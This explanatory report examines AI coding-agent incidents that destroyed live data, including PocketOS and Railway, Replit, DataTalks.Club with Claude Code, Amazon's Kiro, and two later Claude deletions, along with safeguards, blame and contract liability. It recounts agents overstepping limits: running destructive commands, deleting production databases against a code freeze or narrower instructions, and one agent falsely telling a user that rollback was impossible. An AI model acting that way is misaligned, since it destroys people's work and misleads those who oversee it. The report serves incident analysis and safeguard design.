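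**Approval outside the agent's reach** comes closest to what Crane wanted, which was approval by text message or email. In the 2025 forum thread, a user replying to tlonny proposed requiring two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone) to delete important databases. Another user answered that Railway already required it from customers who had switched it on. The agent's command went through with only the token.

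Crane apparently went further in the online discussion and wrote that all destructive actions should require a human. A developer objected that companies could then no longer automate any deletions. Another asked how a service could be sure that a person was answering, since a customer might give the agent access to their inbox. Both objections are weaker if the requirement covers only a few things, such as live databases, and not temporary test volumes.

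**A waiting period** does not depend on who confirms the operation. Crane complained in his post that Railway's API had no "destructive-operation cooldown", but he did not include one in his five demands. Abdelwahab described the general idea as "make the destructive thing slow".

Some developers also saw drawbacks to delaying deletion. Customers may have to pay for storage they no longer want, and a person who asks a company to erase their data under European privacy law may object if the company only hides it at first. Both problems are small when the delay is two days. The objections are stronger against proposals to block the deletion of backups for longer, because the company would have to decide who pays for the storage and what to do when a court or a customer demands immediate erasure.

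## Who took the blame in similar cases, and who could be made to pay?

Coding agents had wiped live systems before April 2026. In those cases, Replit's chief executive blamed his company's product, the founder of DataTalks.Club blamed himself, and Amazon blamed "user error" by its staff.

The Replit case came first, in July 2025. Fortune reported that Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing Replit's agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The deletion clearly violated the project's "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself.

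Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and Railway's Cooper said much the same nine months later. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode. The separation was probably the most valuable change because it is an enforced control. A planning mode can fail if the software behind it is faulty, as Cursor's customers found with Plan Mode.

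### The user who blamed himself

Grigorev blamed himself for the loss at DataTalks.Club in February 2026. "This incident was my fault", he wrote in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud systems and uses a "state file" to record which ones exist. He had moved to a new computer without that file, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began building everything again.

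Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. He then gave Claude an archive from his old computer that contained the original state file. Claude unpacked the archive without him noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, and ran "terraform destroy", which deleted the real course platform and 2.5 years of student work.

He had more reason to blame himself than most users would. Claude had advised him to keep his new website separate from the course platform, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude also told him it was going to run "terraform destroy", and he let it because the explanation sounded logical. The agent did make a mistake, since he had asked it to remove only duplicates. But it had told him about the command first, so The Blaze was hardly accurate in presenting the loss as an AI's "sudden disobedience".

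Grigorev's automated backups disappeared along with the database. AWS support then found a snapshot that he could not see in his account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. This closely resembles what happened at Railway. It also weakens the claim in O'Reilly's commentary that a valid deletion request to a large cloud company would have permanently destroyed the data. But Grigorev had no guarantee of recovery, and he paid about 10% more for faster support.

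Grigorev no longer lets agents run his Terraform commands. He now carries out every destructive action himself and keeps backups that Terraform does not control. Every night, an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it works. A similar test at PocketOS would have exposed the three-month gap in its backups long before it needed them.

### Amazon and Kiro

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, had an outage in one of Amazon's 39 cloud regions. No loss of customer data was reported. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had decided to "delete and re-create the environment".

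Amazon replied publicly that the cause was misconfigured access controls, "not AI", and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. GeekWire called the rebuttal unusually pointed. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the same error, but pointed out that an AI agent had made it this time.

Like Priebe's account of PocketOS, Amazon's argument leaves out what the agent did and why. But the "user" was one of Amazon's own engineers, not a customer, and the company accepted that it had set up access wrongly. It then required a second person to review access to production systems. Amazon thus admitted a fault in its operations while defending a product it sells.

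Amazon made a similar distinction in a second statement, about outages on its shopping site. In one of them, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI" but conceded that its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. Its claim that AI wasn't involved is less convincing than its concession, because the tool had supplied the bad advice.

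### Did the argument change after PocketOS?

Two widely reported cases from later in 2026 suggest that it changed only a little. In August, the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude to write a script that would clean up temporary files left by other agents. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Claude began a safety review of the script. Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and switched Guillemot to lower-ranked models, ending with Opus 4.8. That model ran the test and deleted 700 GB of his files, including a week's work.

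The article's full headline suggests that the automatic switch may have contributed. This shifts some suspicion from the model to the software around it, which few headlines about PocketOS did. But nobody has shown that the original model would have run the test safely.

In the September case, a developer had asked Claude Code to copy some files, fix the copies and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), a Ukrainian report, explains that the test copy contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the developer's working files. Claude followed the pointers while cleaning up and deleted about 55,550 files, when it was meant to delete only about 7,300. It also destroyed the stored file contents that Git would have needed to restore the rest.

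As at PocketOS, the test environment may have been less separate from the live files than it appeared. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* described an agent "going rogue on your own files", although the agent had followed a pointer by mistake. The developer's Reddit post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days. According to a bot's summary of the replies, the community blamed the developer for neglecting basic practices, such as backing up the files to a remote service. Fadilpašić (2026) used the subheading "A classic case of FAFO, Reddit agrees" in *'I broke something'*. FAFO is slang for taking a foolish risk and suffering the consequences.

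Claude reported the damage unprompted, telling the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something, whereas Crane had to ask his agent for an explanation. A quick warning is more useful than a dramatic confession because the user can stop work before overwriting files that recovery software might still find.

### Are these failures of tools?

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, rejected the choice between blaming the agent and blaming the user: "These catastrophic failures aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures." The post appeared on 30 July on the blog of Prisma, a database software company, and promoted Prisma 8, a new version of the company's own tool, so Prisma had an obvious interest in this diagnosis.

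The post is more credible than most marketing because Madden admitted that Prisma had been part of the problem. When a database got into a state that older versions of Prisma could not handle, they suggested a command that wipes the whole database. Madden also described error messages from database tools that name the option for skipping a safety check. An agent trying to complete a task may use that option. Prisma 8 has no command for wiping a database, and if an agent's change would destroy data, Prisma 8 stops and lists exactly what would be lost.

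Prisma 8 would not have saved PocketOS's data, because the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API without using any database software. Madden conceded that no tool can stop a program with the production credentials from connecting to the database directly. The general argument still applies to Railway's API.

Madden's examples include both the Replit and DataTalks.Club deletions. Grigorev treats the DataTalks.Club loss as evidence of a careless user, The Blaze treats it as evidence of a disobedient AI, and Madden treats it as evidence of a bad tool. They agree on most of the events, so they disagree mainly about which factor matters most.

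### Do companies that run everything accept fault more readily?

A company that supplies both the agent and the hosting has fewer others to blame, so it might accept fault sooner than a company that is one of several suppliers.

| Incident | Who supplied the agent and the hosting | Who accepted fault |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Replit supplied both | Replit |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Amazon supplied both and employed the user | Amazon, for its access controls but not for Kiro |
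| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Anthropic supplied the agent, Amazon the hosting | The user |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Cursor supplied the agent with Anthropic's model, Railway the hosting | Railway for part, and later Crane for part |

Replit fits this idea well, but Amazon fits it only partly, since it kept its AI product out of the explanation. Although Railway was one company in a chain, it admitted several faults within four days, while Cursor and Anthropic stayed silent.

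Another explanation is that companies find it easier to admit a fault once they have a fix to announce. Replit, Amazon and Railway all announced new safeguards along with their admissions. Railway was vaguest about its tokens, the area where it changed the least.

Neither explanation has much evidence behind it. These four incidents became public because someone posted about them or a journalist found out, and a company that quietly restored a customer's data would not appear in the table. The cases also differ in the size of the loss, the publicity and the threat of legal action. Only two of the companies ran both the agent and the hosting, so one different response would change the result.

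### What would the contracts allow?

Accepting fault in public does not oblige a company to pay. PocketOS's rights depend largely on which contracts it had, and that is not known. Cursor's *Terms of Service* cover ordinary customers, while its *Master Services Agreement* covers companies that have signed up to it. Railway summarises its standard terms in its *Terms of Service* and has a separate contract for large customers, the *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026). Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that buy access to Claude directly.

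| Contract | What the customer must do | Limit on what the company pays | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, standard | Evaluate the AI's output and bear the risk of using it | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | September 2026; the April cap may have differed |
| Cursor, master agreement | Keep backups of its data | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence and a few other cases; nothing for lost data | October 2026 |
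| Railway, standard | Keep its account and credentials secure | A cap, with no figure in the summary | Undated summary |
| Railway, enterprise | Make its own backups and answer for all use of its access | Caps on direct and indirect damages | Updated 29 January 2026 |
| Anthropic, commercial | Decide where a person should review the output | 12 months' fees; nothing for lost data | November 2026 |

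If Cursor's September cap had applied in April, a customer paying $200 a month could have recovered at most $1,200. Windsurf, a rival coding tool, uses the same formula in its terms, six months' fees or $100, according to ConductAtlas' *Aggregate Liability Cap*.

The version of Cursor's standard terms in force on 24 April was dated 13 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Cursor had required users to accept all the risks of using the AI's suggestions since June 2025.

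The most relevant clause makes customers "solely responsible" for the results if they enable automatic execution, which lets code run without review. It lists data loss among the risks, according to a 30 April copy quoted in ConductAtlas' *Auto-Code Execution Risk Assumption*. The clause would probably cover PocketOS if someone there had switched on "Run Everything", but it would not obviously apply if Cursor's approval prompts or sandbox had failed. PocketOS's settings are still unknown, and they could decide much of a legal dispute as well as the public one.

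The clause may be harder to apply to newer customers. It covers people who "enable" automatic execution, but Auto-review is now the default and lets many commands run without a prompt. A customer who never changed a setting could argue that they didn't enable automatic execution.

Under Railway's enterprise contract, customers were responsible for their own backups and were not meant to keep their data only on Railway. If PocketOS was on that contract, Railway could argue that relying on a three-month-old copy was PocketOS's own failure. Railway also promised reasonable safeguards for customer data, but if it broke that promise and did not fix the problem, the customer's only remedy was to end the contract, which would do little for a company that had already lost its database.

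PocketOS used Claude through Cursor, so it probably had no contract with Anthropic for this work. If so, Anthropic's liability cap might not bind PocketOS, but PocketOS would also have no contractual promise from Anthropic to enforce. Cursor tries to protect its AI model suppliers too, by disclaiming warranties on their behalf in its master agreement.

### What could PocketOS claim?

PocketOS could argue that Cursor or Railway broke its contract. It would have a better chance against Cursor under the master agreement, in which Cursor promises that its product will work substantially as documented. Cursor could be in breach if the sandbox should have blocked the agent's request and did not. Under the standard terms, Cursor provides the product "as is" and makes no such promise.

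A claim for misleading advertising would be closer to Crane's public complaint. PocketOS would have to identify a false statement and show that relying on it led to the loss. Cursor's line about "Destructive Guardrails" might be too vague to count as false, and Railway could answer a complaint about its 48-hour grace period by pointing to the warning in its API documentation. Cursor also states in its standard terms that they are the entire agreement, which would make it harder for PocketOS to rely on promises made elsewhere. Courts in many US states refuse to enforce liability limits in cases of fraud, but proving fraud would require much stronger evidence than an overstated advertisement.

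PocketOS could also claim negligence, arguing that a careful hosting company would have delayed an irreversible deletion. The earlier loss reported by antjanlaban would help, because it shows that Railway had notice of the danger. But many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially between companies that have a contract. A court could also reduce any award because PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it. The restriction on claims for financial losses would also hamper a product liability claim, and courts disagree about when software counts as a product.

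Even a successful claim might not be worth much. Railway returned the data, so PocketOS's remaining losses would mostly be staff time, billing corrections and lost business. Cursor's standard terms exclude lost profits and damage to reputation. A complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices deceptive business practices, could lead to an investigation, but ConductAtlas notes that filing one does not bring compensation.

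### What about the rental firms?

The rental firms' most direct claim would be against PocketOS, which had agreed to provide them with a booking system. They could argue that it broke that agreement or failed to take reasonable care of their records. PocketOS's terms may limit what it owes them, and each firm would need to show what the missing bookings had cost it. A firm that could prove only a few lost rentals might spend more on a lawyer than it recovered.

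They presumably had no contract with Cursor, Railway or Anthropic covering PocketOS's systems, so those companies' liability caps might not apply to them. But they would have to rely mainly on claims such as negligence, where the restriction on recovering purely financial losses is a serious obstacle. If they sued Cursor, it could try to recover its costs from PocketOS, because Cursor's standard terms make customers cover claims arising from their misuse of the product.

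PocketOS could therefore owe its customers more than it could recover from its suppliers. Small software companies that build on other companies' services often face this problem, and an agent with access to live data makes it worse.

### Has anyone brought a claim?

No claim over the deletion is publicly known, either from PocketOS, whose founder had contacted lawyers, or from the rental firms. But a claim could exist without the public knowing, because arbitration is private. ConductAtlas' *Mandatory Arbitration and Class Action Waiver* shows that Cursor's April terms sent most disputes to arbitration unless the customer had opted out within 30 days of agreeing to the terms. Railway's standard terms also provide for arbitration.

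According to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026), new terms that took effect on 13 August require Cursor's customers to bring disputes in courts in two Texas counties. Customers have one year to bring a federal claim and two years to bring a state-law claim. Cursor wrote that the choice of Texas courts applies regardless of when the events took place, so it could cover the April deletion if PocketOS has kept using the product. If the new time limits also apply, PocketOS has until April 2027 to bring a federal claim against Cursor and until April 2028 to bring a state-law claim.
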